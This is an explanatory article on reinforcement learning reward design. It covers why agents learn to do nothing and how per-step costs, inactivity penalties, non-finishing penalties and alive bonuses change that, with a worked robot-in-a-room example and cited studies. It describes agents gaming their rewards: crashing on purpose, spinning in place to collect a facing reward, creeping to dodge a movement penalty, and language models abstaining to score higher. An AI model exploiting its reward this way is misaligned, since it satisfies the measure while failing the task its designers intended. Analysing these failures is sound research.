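# Per-step costs and inactivity penalties as remedies for idle reinforcement learning agents

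## Why an agent may do nothing, and the charges meant to stop it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total reward. Researchers train game players, walking robots and language models this way. A common problem is that the agent learns to do nothing, which often scores well under the reward its designer wrote. The usual remedy is to penalize idleness through a small deduction for every time step, a penalty for standing still, or a penalty for not finishing. These penalties are easy to add, but they also change behaviour in ways the designer did not plan, from needless haste to deliberate crashes.

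### A robot and a room

Suppose a wheeled robot starts at one wall of a room and has to reach a door in the opposite wall without hitting the chairs in between. At each discrete time step, the robot moves or stays where it is, then receives a reward. The designer sets a goal reward G of 10 for reaching the door, a failure penalty D of 30 for hitting a chair, and a reward of 0 for every other step. A careful crossing takes 40 steps.

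An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the robot reaches the door or collides. Both outcomes are terminal states, meaning that no reward or cost follows them. A robot that did neither could go on forever, so the designer also cuts the episode off at a time limit T, here 200 steps. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Under the idle policy, the robot takes no useful action for the whole episode, which in this room means staying at the wall.

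The learning algorithm maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. With a time limit it has the form

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies. At γ = 1 the door is worth 10 whenever the robot gets there. At γ = 0.99 a door reached on step 40 is worth only 6.76 from the starting wall. A fixed time limit keeps the sum finite even at γ = 1, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, but practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 anyway to give near rewards priority.

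Doing nothing is sometimes the best choice. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put lost nothing, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to walk to the nearest goal when it was within reach and otherwise to stay in place, because moving without reaching a goal only loses points. An agent that couldn't see the time kept setting out for goals it could not reach. Idleness therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, and the designer has to find its cause, which may be the reward rule, the odds of success, or the course of training.

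### A rule that only forbids

Suppose the designer had left out the goal reward and kept only the rule against hitting a chair. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, can show exactly why a robot could satisfy this rule by doing nothing. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes the version for episodes that end. A trace lists which statements are true at each step. "Always φ" holds on a trace if φ is true at every step, and "eventually φ" holds if φ is true at one or more steps. Suppose the robot starts in a clear spot, in a room where nothing else moves, and stays there. "Unsafe", meaning that the robot is hitting a chair, is false at the first step and nothing changes afterward, so "always not unsafe" holds. If a collision carries a penalty of 30 and everything else gives 0, the idle policy has a return of 0, which is already the maximum,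 so a better learning algorithm would not help.

Rules that require a response can fail in the same way. "Whenever asked, respond" becomes "always (if requested, then eventually granted)". An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so on a trace with no requests the rule holds at every step, whether or not the system would have granted anything. Bacchiani gives an example in FrozenLake, a standard grid task with holes to avoid, using a rule under which stepping on a certain square creates a duty to visit a reset square later. Of two eight-move paths to the goal, one crosses the first square and then visits the reset square, while the other never touches the first square. Both satisfy the rule and earn the same return, so neither measure distinguishes the path that performed the duty from the one that avoided incurring it.

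The same issue comes up in robot verification. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) separate safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually does), and remark that a controller that is only safe is trivial to design, "just never move". One of their safety notions, passive safety, requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero only when the robot is moving, so a parked robot satisfies it even while something is running into it. They therefore prove separately that their robots can reach a waypoint. They find such proofs usually much harder than safety proofs, because the designer must first define progress and specify how much obstruction the robot has to handle.

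Training results support this reasoning. In *RLVP* (2026), penalizing the agent's conduct without rewarding the outcome drove task success to zero in every run, a result the paper calls the "inaction trap". Adding a reward for arrival gives the agent a reason to act. In the room example, a crossing that is certain to succeed then returns 10 while idling returns 0, but few crossings are certain to succeed.

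### When trying is worth less than staying

Let p be the probability that the robot gets across. Without discounting, an attempt is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is zero when

$$p = \frac{D}{G + D} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75$$

For a robot that succeeds 70% of the time, the expected reward is −2 for trying and 0 for staying at the wall. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the expected reward for trying rises to 6.

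*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form of this sum to test reward functions for self-driving cars. It compares staying parked with a gamble between completing a trip and crashing, and solves for the indifference point, the probability of completing the trip at which the two options have equal value. Below that probability, the reward function favours staying parked. This can be sensible, and Knox and colleagues note that human drivers sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. Whether the idle robot is being sensible depends on whether a penalty of 30 accurately reflects how bad it is to hit a chair.

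Discounting changes the success rate the robot needs before crossing has a higher expected return than staying still. If collisions tend to happen around step 20, halfway across, then at γ = 0.99 the penalty shrinks to 24.8 and the more distant goal reward shrinks to 6.76, so the robot needs a success rate of about 79%. A designer who lowers γ to make training more stable also makes idleness more attractive, probably without meaning to.

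Some published rewards favor trying even when success is unlikely. The robot in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023) receives 200 for reaching its target, −20 for a collision, and 0 if 500 steps pass with neither. The same undiscounted formula puts its indifference point at a success rate of 20/220, or about 9%. Above that rate, the robot gains by trying, even though idling carries no penalty.

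Penalties for effort and rough motion, like those for collisions, can discourage an agent from acting. Reward functions for legged robots usually include them, and standing still avoids most of them. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that ignored the reward for following a commanded speed and stood still, because this kept several penalties low at once. A penalty on energy use also favours standing still. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) estimates a walker's energy use per second, per kilogram of body mass, as 2.23 + 1.26v² joules at a speed of v metres per second. Walking at 1.33 m/s, the speed that uses the least energy per metre, therefore uses twice as much energy per second as standing. Language models can have a similar incentive to abstain. *Abstention as an Action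 Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives conditions under which a model penalised for errors scores higher by always abstaining than it did before training.

### A learner that has met only losses

The success rate p depends on the robot's current policy, which is close to random early in training. At that stage the robot hits a chair nearly every time, so its attempts return about −30, while staying returns 0. An algorithm that learns from those attempts will shift towards staying, even if a trained robot could cross 95 times in 100 and average 8. Knox and colleagues describe the same risk for cars, where a heavy collision penalty may lead the algorithm to learn, correctly, that its current policy is too unsafe to drive, and then to get stuck in a local optimum of not moving. A local optimum is a policy that does better than similar policies but worse than some quite different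 one.

In the Atari games Pitfall! and Tennis, random play is more likely to lose points than to win them, and many simpler agents learn to stay put, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that losses in Pitfall! can be as small as 1 point, while gains run from 2,000 to 5,000. Many training set-ups clip rewards to a small fixed range, which makes a lost point count about as much as a treasure. Because losses are common and treasures rare, learning then becomes nearly impossible. The method in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) still eventually averaged a score above zero, after storing even the losing routes and sending the agent back to rarely visited places.

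A penalty for idleness does not always get an agent to move. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021), a robot was penalized for as long as it faced the wrong way. When the starting angle was large, several early policies did not move at all, which avoided the risk of a collision but kept incurring the penalty. Part of the remedy was to start with easy angles and make them harder over time. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that standing still is a good local minimum when motion carries a high penalty, and phases the penalties in gradually so that the robot learns to walk first.

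A designer can tell a bad reward from a failed search by checking what the best policy under that reward would do. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, students set the reward for falling into a pit to +5, and the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. Value iteration, a method that computes the best policy exactly on small problems, found a policy that still went to the goal, for a value of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent had not explored far enough to discover this. The same check works for an idle agent. If the best policy also stays put, the reward needs changing, and if it moves, the training needs changing. On problems too large to solve exactly, a designer can at least write or demonstrate one decent attempt at the task and compare its return with that of idling.

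### Three charges and a bonus

A per-step cost subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward at every time step until the episode ends:

$$r'_t = r_t - c$$

Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, use a simple per-step penalty for a robot arm, which gets a positive reward on reaching the goal and a negative "live" reward on every other step. Kwiatkowski and colleagues list the same term as "urgency". With a penalty of c = 0.1 per step, the idle robot in the room ends on −20 after 200 steps, while a robot that crosses in 40 steps loses 4 to the penalty.

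An inactivity penalty subtracts an amount k only on steps where some test finds the agent inactive:

$$r'_t = r_t - k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{inactive at } t]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot −1 whenever it moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from its target. The policy otherwise waited until the last moment and then ran, because the reward for being at the target came only in the last second of a six-second episode, walking drew penalties throughout, and discounting makes a late penalty count for less than an early one. In the room, suppose the test is "has not moved for ten steps" and k is 0.1. The idle robot receives the penalty at every step from 10 to 200, which is 191 times,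 and ends with −19.1.

A non-finishing penalty is a single charge F on the last step of an episode in which the agent did not reach the goal:

$$r'_{\text{end}} = r_{\text{end}} - F \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{goal not reached}]$$

With F = 20, the idle robot again ends with −20. A robot that hits a chair also fails to reach the goal, so it incurs F as well as D.

The alive bonus has the opposite sign to the per-step cost, so the agent gains b for every step it survives. Designers use it where staying upright is a large part of the task. The walking robots in *Shape Your Body* (2026) receive two constant alive terms with coefficients of 0.05 each, alongside rewards for following a commanded velocity (2.0 and 1.0) and nineteen penalty terms. In a task with a destination, the bonus can reward idling more than arriving. At b = 0.1, the idle robot in the room collects 20, while a perfect crossing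 collects 10 for the door and 4 for the forty steps before the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated one-legged hopper, which learned, with γ = 1 and no clock, to stay actively in place and collect the bonus.

The idle policy's return over 200 steps comes out as follows.

| Term added to the reward | Idle return, γ = 1 | Idle return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
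| Per-step cost, c = 0.1 | −20 | −8.66 |
| Inactivity penalty, k = 0.1 after ten still steps | −19.1 | −7.80 |
| Non-finishing penalty, F = 20 | −20 | −2.71 |
| Alive bonus, b = 0.1 | +20 | +8.66 |

Discounting reduces the non-finishing penalty F the most because the whole penalty comes at the end of the episode. F would have to be about 64 to have the same discounted value at the starting wall as a per-step cost of 0.1.

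Lowering the return from idling does not guarantee that the robot will move, because trying may incur charges too. Without discounting, the robot that succeeds 70% of the time takes 34 steps per attempt on average. Under a per-step cost of c, its expected return is −2 − 34c from trying and −200c from idling. Trying is better once c exceeds roughly 0.012, so a very small cost is enough to make this robot move. But suppose c is 0.2 and the door is locked. Idling now returns −40, while driving into a chair five steps away returns −31, so the best policy is to crash on purpose, a behaviour known as death-seeking. The designer therefore has to consider both how large a cost is needed to make the agent act and what else that cost will make it do.

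## How a cost on every step makes an agent finish its task

A per-step cost can be the whole reward function. The agent receives −1 at every step and no reward for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the minimum-time formulation. An agent that arrives on step N has a return of −N, so the policy with the highest return is the one that arrives soonest.

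Without the chairs in the robot's room, only reaching the door ends an episode. A 40-step crossing then returns −40, and a wandering 55-step crossing returns −55. The designer doesn't have to choose a reward for reaching the door or describe a good route.

### What idling costs

With no time limit and no discounting, the idle robot loses one point per step forever. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give the general theory in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, for an agent that must reach a destination at the lowest expected cost when its moves may have random results. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. They credit the idea to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

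A policy is improper if it has any chance of never reaching the goal. The idle policy is improper, and so is one that crosses the room 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise circles a pillar forever. If q is the probability of never arriving and c is the cost of each step, the expected cost after t steps is at least qct, which grows without limit for any positive q and c.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that some optimal policy is proper, assuming that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from some starting state. A cost on every step guarantees the second assumption but not the first. If the door to the room is locked, every policy has infinite cost, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another.

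Even a tiny cost is enough for this argument. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) handles problems with some free steps by adding a small positive cost to every step, which gives every improper policy infinite cost from some state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that their results no longer hold in problems where waiting is free until the agent chooses to stop and collect a payoff. Never stopping is a poor policy in such problems, but its cost is zero rather than infinite.

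Discounting puts a ceiling on the cost of idling:

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

At c = 1 and γ = 0.99, idling forever costs 100, while a 40-step crossing costs 33.1. A crossing of d steps always costs less than idling, by γ^d/(1 − γ), but the advantage shrinks quickly with distance, from 66.9 for a door 40 steps away to 0.66 for one 500 steps away. This comparison also relies on every step costing the same. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that when some steps cost more than others, the best discounted policy may cycle and never reach a goal it could have reached.

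A time limit also caps the total penalty an agent can receive in an episode. Vasan and colleagues avoid this cap by continuing the episode after a timeout. They move the robot to a new starting position, keep the same goal, and continue counting steps, adding a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 100 steps, and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385. An agent that never reaches the goal keeps accumulating penalties without limit.

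### Two rewards with the same best policy

An alternative to penalizing every step is to reward the agent only for reaching the goal. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares the two approaches. The goal-reward representation gives +1 for the action that reaches the goal and 0 for every other action, while the action-penalty representation gives −1 for every action.

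Under the goal reward, arriving on step d returns γ^(d−1), so only discounting makes a short route better than a long one. The discounted return under the action penalty can be written in terms of that same quantity:

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{d-1}$$

The step-cost return is the goal-reward return multiplied by a positive constant, minus another constant. The two representations therefore rank all policies in the same order, with the idle policy last, provided that reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode and there is no time limit. An agent that could compute the best policy would behave identically under either representation, but an agent that has to learn behaves differently under the two even before it first reaches the goal.

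### Why untried actions look better

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. The value estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterward. In the simplest version the agent always takes the action with the highest value, breaks ties arbitrarily, and then overwrites the value of the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

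Here r is the reward the agent just received and s′ is the state it moved to. Designers commonly start with a table of zeros.

The robot starts at the wall, where "stay" and "forward" are both worth 0, and chooses "stay". Under the action penalty with γ = 1, the new value of "stay" is −1 + 0 = −1. "Forward" is still worth 0, so the robot moves on the next step, and "forward" drops to −1 too. The second square has three untried actions. If the robot picks "back", that action drops to −2, because the best value at the wall is now −1. At the wall, "stay" and "forward" are tied. If the robot stays once more, "stay" falls to −2, and the robot then moves forward. In the second square, "back" now has the lowest value, so the robot takes one of the two actions it has not tried.

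An action keeps its initial value of zero until the robot tries it. Every action has a cost, so zero is too high a value for any untried action. Each visit to a familiar area lowers the values there until the action that leads out has the highest value left.

Under the goal reward, the same update gives 0 + γ·0 = 0. The table doesn't change until the robot happens to reach the door, so before then it holds no record of where the robot has been. Koenig points out that the agent at best performs a random walk, and that it may cycle forever if it breaks ties in a fixed order. If "stay" comes first in that order, the robot stays at the wall forever, even though reaching the door earns the highest reward.

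Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, work out the general rule. Let r be the reward on every step that does not reach the goal. An agent that never arrives then has the value r/(1 − γ), the same ceiling as before with its sign reversed. Write Q₀ for the value in every cell of the initial table and α for the learning rate, the fraction of the way each update moves an old value toward its new one. The first update, if it does not involve the goal, is

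$$Q_0 \leftarrow Q_0 + \alpha(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{r}{1-\gamma} - Q_0\right)$$

If the initial value Q₀ is above r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward per step, visited states lose value and the agent explores systematically. If the two are equal, the values don't change and the agent moves at random. If Q₀ is below, visited states gain value and the agent keeps returning to them, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". With γ = 0.99, a per-step cost of 0.1 puts the threshold at −10, so an agent whose values start at zero explores systematically. A goal reward alone puts the threshold at zero. An alive bonus of 0.1 puts it at +10, so the same agent keeps returning to states it has already visited.

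A step cost is one way to make the starting values optimistic, and raising the values themselves is the other. Matignon and colleagues raised them in a maze of 400 squares with a goal reward of 1. In the early trials, the agent reached the goal sooner with starting values above zero than with values of zero. With the higher values, it also kept exploring when it no longer needed to, and its routes were longer for some later trials.

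### From exponential to cubic

In the early 1990s, it was unclear how much this mattered. Steven Whitehead had proved that Q-learning could need a number of steps exponential in the number of states before it first reached a goal, yet experimenters kept reporting good results. Koenig and Simmons traced the discrepancy to how the task was represented, first in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and again in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

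They analyze how many steps an agent takes to first reach the goal in a world of n states, where each action always has the same effect and the agent can get from any state to any other. With goal reward and a table of zeros, the average number of steps can be exponential in n. With the action penalty, it is at most proportional to n³, and Koenig shows that this holds with or without discounting. The same bound applies to goal reward with a table of ones.

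In a corridor of twenty doors, for example, each door has two buttons, one that lets the robot through and one that sends it back to the start. A robot pressing at random needs twenty correct presses in a row, which takes 2,097,150 presses on average. Under the action penalty without discounting, a robot needs at most 650 presses, however it breaks ties.

The smaller figure comes from the limit on how far the forty values in the table can fall in total. Each press uses up one point of that total, apart from a small correction for presses that leave the robot where it was. No value can fall further than the true cost of reaching the goal through its button, which is at most 21. The same counting gives the general bound, because a world of n states has at most about n² distinct actions, and the value of each can fall by at most about n.

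Koenig and Simmons also show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no algorithm can do better than n³ in the worst case if it starts without knowing what its actions do. They describe one world in which any such algorithm may need (n³ − n)/6 steps. An agent that builds a map and plans with it can still do much better in particular worlds, including one where it needs on the order of n² steps while Q-learning may need n³.

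These are worst cases, and in an easy world the penalty may not help. Georgiev and colleagues ran a deterministic form of Q-learning with equal step costs on a set of grid worlds, and the agents preferred untried actions, as expected. In grids with many obstacles and few free squares, an agent that mostly chose the actions with the best estimated values found the goal sooner than one that moved more randomly. In a large open grid with a distant goal, purely random movement was faster.

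The proofs also cover only actions with predictable results. Koenig notes that when results are uncertain, a run of bad luck can push an action's estimated value below its true value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try that action again and never correct the mistake. Optimism no longer leads the agent to that action, so it needs some deliberate randomness to try it again.

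### The 60-state chain

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared three reward schemes on a row of 60 states, with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, can only move left or right, and must reach a goal at the right end. The schemes were a goal reward of +1, a penalty of −1 per step, and a "combo" of the two, chosen by linear programming as the best rewards between −1 and 1.

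For each they computed the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

The numbers can be calculated by hand at the left end of the chain, where pressing left wastes one step. Under the penalty, the wasted step adds another −1 59 steps later, which is discounted to −0.0485 because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. Under the goal reward, it delays the +1 by one step, which loses 5% of 0.0485, or 0.0024. The combo has both effects, so its gap is the sum of the two.

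Sowerby and colleagues measured learning speed by counting the steps on which the agent's preferred action was the right one. Agents learned about equally fast with the penalty and the combo, and more slowly with the goal reward, as expected from the gaps. But the small gap probably didn't cause the slower learning. Raising the goal reward to +20 would widen the gap to 0.048, but an agent with a table of zeros would still have nothing to guide its search until it first reached the goal. The size of the gap should matter more when a neural network replaces the table and its estimates have errors large enough to hide a difference of 0.0024.

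On the chain, extra rewards along the way can also be worse than a plain step cost. Sowerby and colleagues marked every third state as a subgoal and gave it −0.7 instead of −1, which slowed learning compared with the combo. Subgoal rewards that rose toward the goal sped up learning.

### Learning on real robots

Designers of robot tasks usually prefer a guiding reward, which gives feedback at every step on how close the robot is to its goal, because they expect learning from a constant −1 to be too slow. Vasan and colleagues compared the two approaches, first on a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The minimum-time version gave −1 per step until the fingertip was in the target and almost at rest. The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it. A third version, the contact reward, gave +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The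 guiding and contact versions ran in episodes of 1,000 steps.

Thirty agents trained on each version with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and the same settings. The agents trained on the guiding reward learned fastest. The minimum-time agents learned most slowly and most unevenly, but their final policies were the best. They reached the target about three times as fast in the easy task and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. When scored by the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy task and beat them in the hard one.

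Some of this advantage may have come from the rule for ending an episode. Only the minimum-time agents had to slow down at the target to finish, and an arm that arrives almost at rest is more likely to stay there. Because the reward and the stopping rule both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. The gain in speed is harder to explain by the stopping rule, since having to brake should make arrival slower.

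The four real robots learned from camera images, starting from scratch. Before training, Vasan and colleagues let an untrained policy issue random commands for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal by accident. They had concluded from the simulations that about ten such hits were enough. The algorithm trains on batches of 256 past steps drawn from a memory of 100,000, and at ten hits per 20,000 steps, roughly one batch in eight contains a hit. The threshold of ten is therefore a rule of thumb that depends on these settings.

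| Robot and task | Time limit | Accidental hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring a camera close to a bean bag | 3 s / 6 s / 30 s | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 60,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| UR5 arm: reach a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

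All four robots learned their tasks over five runs each. Vasan and colleagues report training times of two to three hours, although Vector's 160,000 steps at ten per second come to 4.4 hours. On the two arms, they repeated the comparison with a guiding reward, which was higher when red pixels were near the centre of the image. The minimum-time policies kept the target in view longer but were only marginally faster, a much smaller gain in speed than on the simulated arm.

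In the Franka row, raising the time limit from 6 to 30 seconds cut the random policy's hits from 13.0 to 7.8. An arm that has drifted into a useless position stays there until the reset, and a shorter limit returns it sooner to a position where it might succeed. In simulation, agents also learned better with the time limits that gave the random policy more hits. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the time limit like any other setting of the algorithm. Doing so doesn't change the task, because a timeout in their formulation doesn't end the episode.

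The need for accidental hits shows a limit of the theory from the 1990s. When values are stored in a table, visiting one state doesn't change the values of the others, so a zero reliably marks a state as new. A neural network also adjusts its estimates for similar states, so a few thousand steps of −1 can lower the estimates for places the robot has never seen as much as for those it has. The step cost then gives the robot little guidance about where to go next, and it has to reach the goal by luck the first few times.

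### Later comparisons

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The agent learned more slowly with −1 per step and +100 at the target than with a reward for each turn in the right direction, but reached the same final performance. In the robot study, the per-step cost also slowed early learning but led to a better final policy. The difference suggests that whether a per-step cost improves the final policy depends on how good the guiding reward is.

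In a network with few inputs, the step cost does seem to help the search. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) used MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Zhou and colleagues extended the valley on the side away from the goal, where the car could then easily get lost, and returned the car to the start at random moments during training. When the reward was +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a moderate rate of resets made the car find the goal more often and learn faster. When the reward was −1 per step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates did some harm. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration was no longer the bottleneck, because the penalty gave the network something to learn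 from at every step.

This evidence is indirect. Zhou and colleagues tuned the algorithm separately for each reward, with a learning rate 40 times higher under the step penalty, so comparing the curves for the two rewards doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The curves do show that help with finding the goal stopped being useful once every step carried a penalty. In the ordinary, shallower valley, resets didn't help under either reward because the car already found its way out reliably. The car's state is also just two numbers, position and speed, which may let a network distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states better than it can with camera images.

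All of these results depend on the cost falling on idle steps as well as active ones. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested a cost that an idle agent could avoid. Their agent has to discover an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. When the only reward was 1 for success, five kinds of network with a memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues then subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path, in episodes of up to 128 steps. The best policy never leaves the path, so the cost did not affect it. Every network's success rate fell to zero, and the agents learned to stay where they incurred no cost.

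The agent can find the path only by stepping off it, so the 1/128 penalty for stepping off punished exploration but not standing still, as in Pardo and colleagues' small grid. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states got the networks with memory moving again, and the two best then succeeded in 55% to 59% of episodes. If the same penalty had applied to every step, an agent that stood still for a whole episode would have lost a full point, as much as it would have earned for succeeding.

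## Penalties for standing still or failing to finish

A per-step cost penalizes a robot halfway across the room as much as one parked at the wall. A designer who objects only to the parked robot can instead penalize steps on which the robot looks idle, or episodes that end before it reaches the door. Penalizing idle steps requires a test for idleness, and most of the difficulties come from that test.

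### What counts as inactive

The simplest way to detect an idle agent is to check which action it chose. *MAPPER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains robots to navigate around one another on a grid, and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for waiting but only 0.1 for moving. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) subtracts 0.5 and 0.3 in a similar task, and nothing once a robot rests on its goal. Training in *PRIMAL* converged poorly without the extra penalty for standing still, even though the robots also learned from an expert planner's demonstrations.

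This test misses a robot that is pushing against a chair leg, because the robot has chosen to move. A speed threshold, like the 0.1 m/s that Rudin and colleagues used, catches that robot but misses one that drives in circles.

An inactivity test can detect circling if it compares positions over time. The simulated swimmer in *Active particles using reinforcement learning to navigate in complex motility landscapes* (2022) has to cross a landscape with patches that slow it down, and in dead ends its path coiled up until it was almost stuck. The swimmer therefore stores 100 of its positions and measures its distance from their average. That distance was around 1.0 for swimmers that moved freely and close to 0 for stuck ones, so the swimmer receives a penalty of 0.4 when the distance is below 0.5. The right threshold depends on the landscape's length scale, so a designer has to set it again for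 a different landscape.

A test can also check whether the agent has achieved anything. In *Two-Timescale Learning Using Idiotypic Behaviour Mediation For A Navigating Mobile Robot* (2010), a robot earns a reward whenever it meets no obstacle, so it could collect rewards forever by circling on the spot. The learning system therefore adjusts the robot's scores after 250 iterations in which the robot has found nothing.

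Most of these penalties stay the same size however long the agent idles. *PokeRL* (2026) instead gives its Pokémon Red agent a small penalty when it has visited a tile more than three times in an episode and a larger one after five visits. A growing penalty allows short pauses while strongly discouraging long ones. But the visit count never resets during the episode, so an agent with good reasons to use the same doorway six times is penalized too.

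### An inspection robot that turned on the spot

In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to move to where its camera can see a given target. At each step, the robot gains up to 0.2 for facing the target and 2.5 per metre for approaching the best viewpoint, and loses 0.05 as a step cost. The episode ends with a reward of +10 if the robot sees the target, or −10 if it collides with something or runs out of time after 100 steps.

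During training the robot often rotated in place until the time ran out, collecting the reward for facing the target. Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty for staying in a small neighbourhood for more than three consecutive steps:

$$r_{\text{move}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if } \max_{j=1,2,3} \lVert p_k - p_{k-j} \rVert < s_{\max}/4 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

p_k is the robot's position at step k, and s_max is its longest possible move, 0.35 m. The penalty applies when the robot is within 8.75 cm of where it was one, two and three steps earlier. The robot's input includes its last three actions, which should help it predict the penalty. The penalty would seem partly random to an agent that cannot observe how long it has been still.

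The published values show why turning on the spot was attractive. Without the movement penalty, a robot that stays still and faces its target gains 0.15 per step after the step cost. Ignoring discounting, it ends the episode with about +5 after losing 10 for running out of time. A quick success over the average distance of 2.1 m returns about +15, and a collision returns about −10. So a robot that still collides in more than about 40% of attempts does better by staying still. With the movement penalty, staying still returns about −43.

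A robot can still avoid the penalty by moving 9 cm in one of every three steps, and if it faces its target, it gains 0.15 for each step of delay. Before discounting, creeping forward therefore earns more reward than walking briskly. Kuhlmann and colleagues don't describe such behaviour, but their two measures, how often the robot sees the target and how long its path is, would not reveal it.

The paper calls the movement penalty particularly effective at getting the robot out of local optima, but reports no training run without it, so how much the penalty contributed to the results is unknown. The finished policy saw the target in 92% of test episodes when the simulator allowed collisions and let the robot slide along walls, and in 81% when it allowed neither.

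### Charging for an unfinished episode

A non-finishing penalty needs no test for idleness, only a check at the end. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, needed one because they wanted simulated walkers to use as little energy as possible. Write the walking-energy formula from earlier as e_s + e_w v², with e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26. The most economical speed, 1.33 m/s, is then v* = √(e_s/e_w), where the walker uses 2e_s per second. Walking a distance d takes d/v* seconds and costs 2e_s d/v*, while standing still until the time limit T costs e_s T. Walking is cheaper only if

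$$T > \frac{2d}{v^*}$$

The episodes last 20 seconds, so if energy use is the only penalty, standing still is best whenever the goal is more than 13.3 m away. Longer episodes would solve this, but they would also slow down training, and the designer cannot easily predict how long detours in a crowd will be.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead charge each walker that has not arrived for the distance d it still has to go. Their "optimal" version assumes that the walker would cover the rest in a straight line at the best speed:

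$$F_{\text{opt}} = 2\sqrt{e_s e_w}\, d$$

This comes to 3.35 joules per kilogram for each remaining metre. Without discounting, standing still now always incurs a larger total penalty than walking straight to the goal. But pushing through a dense crowd takes more energy than the formula assumes, so a walker may do better by walking partway and stopping where the crowd begins.

The "average" version replaces the best speed with the walker's own average speed towards the goal, v̄, which works out as

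$$F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{(e_s + e_w \bar{v}^2)\, d}{\bar{v}}$$

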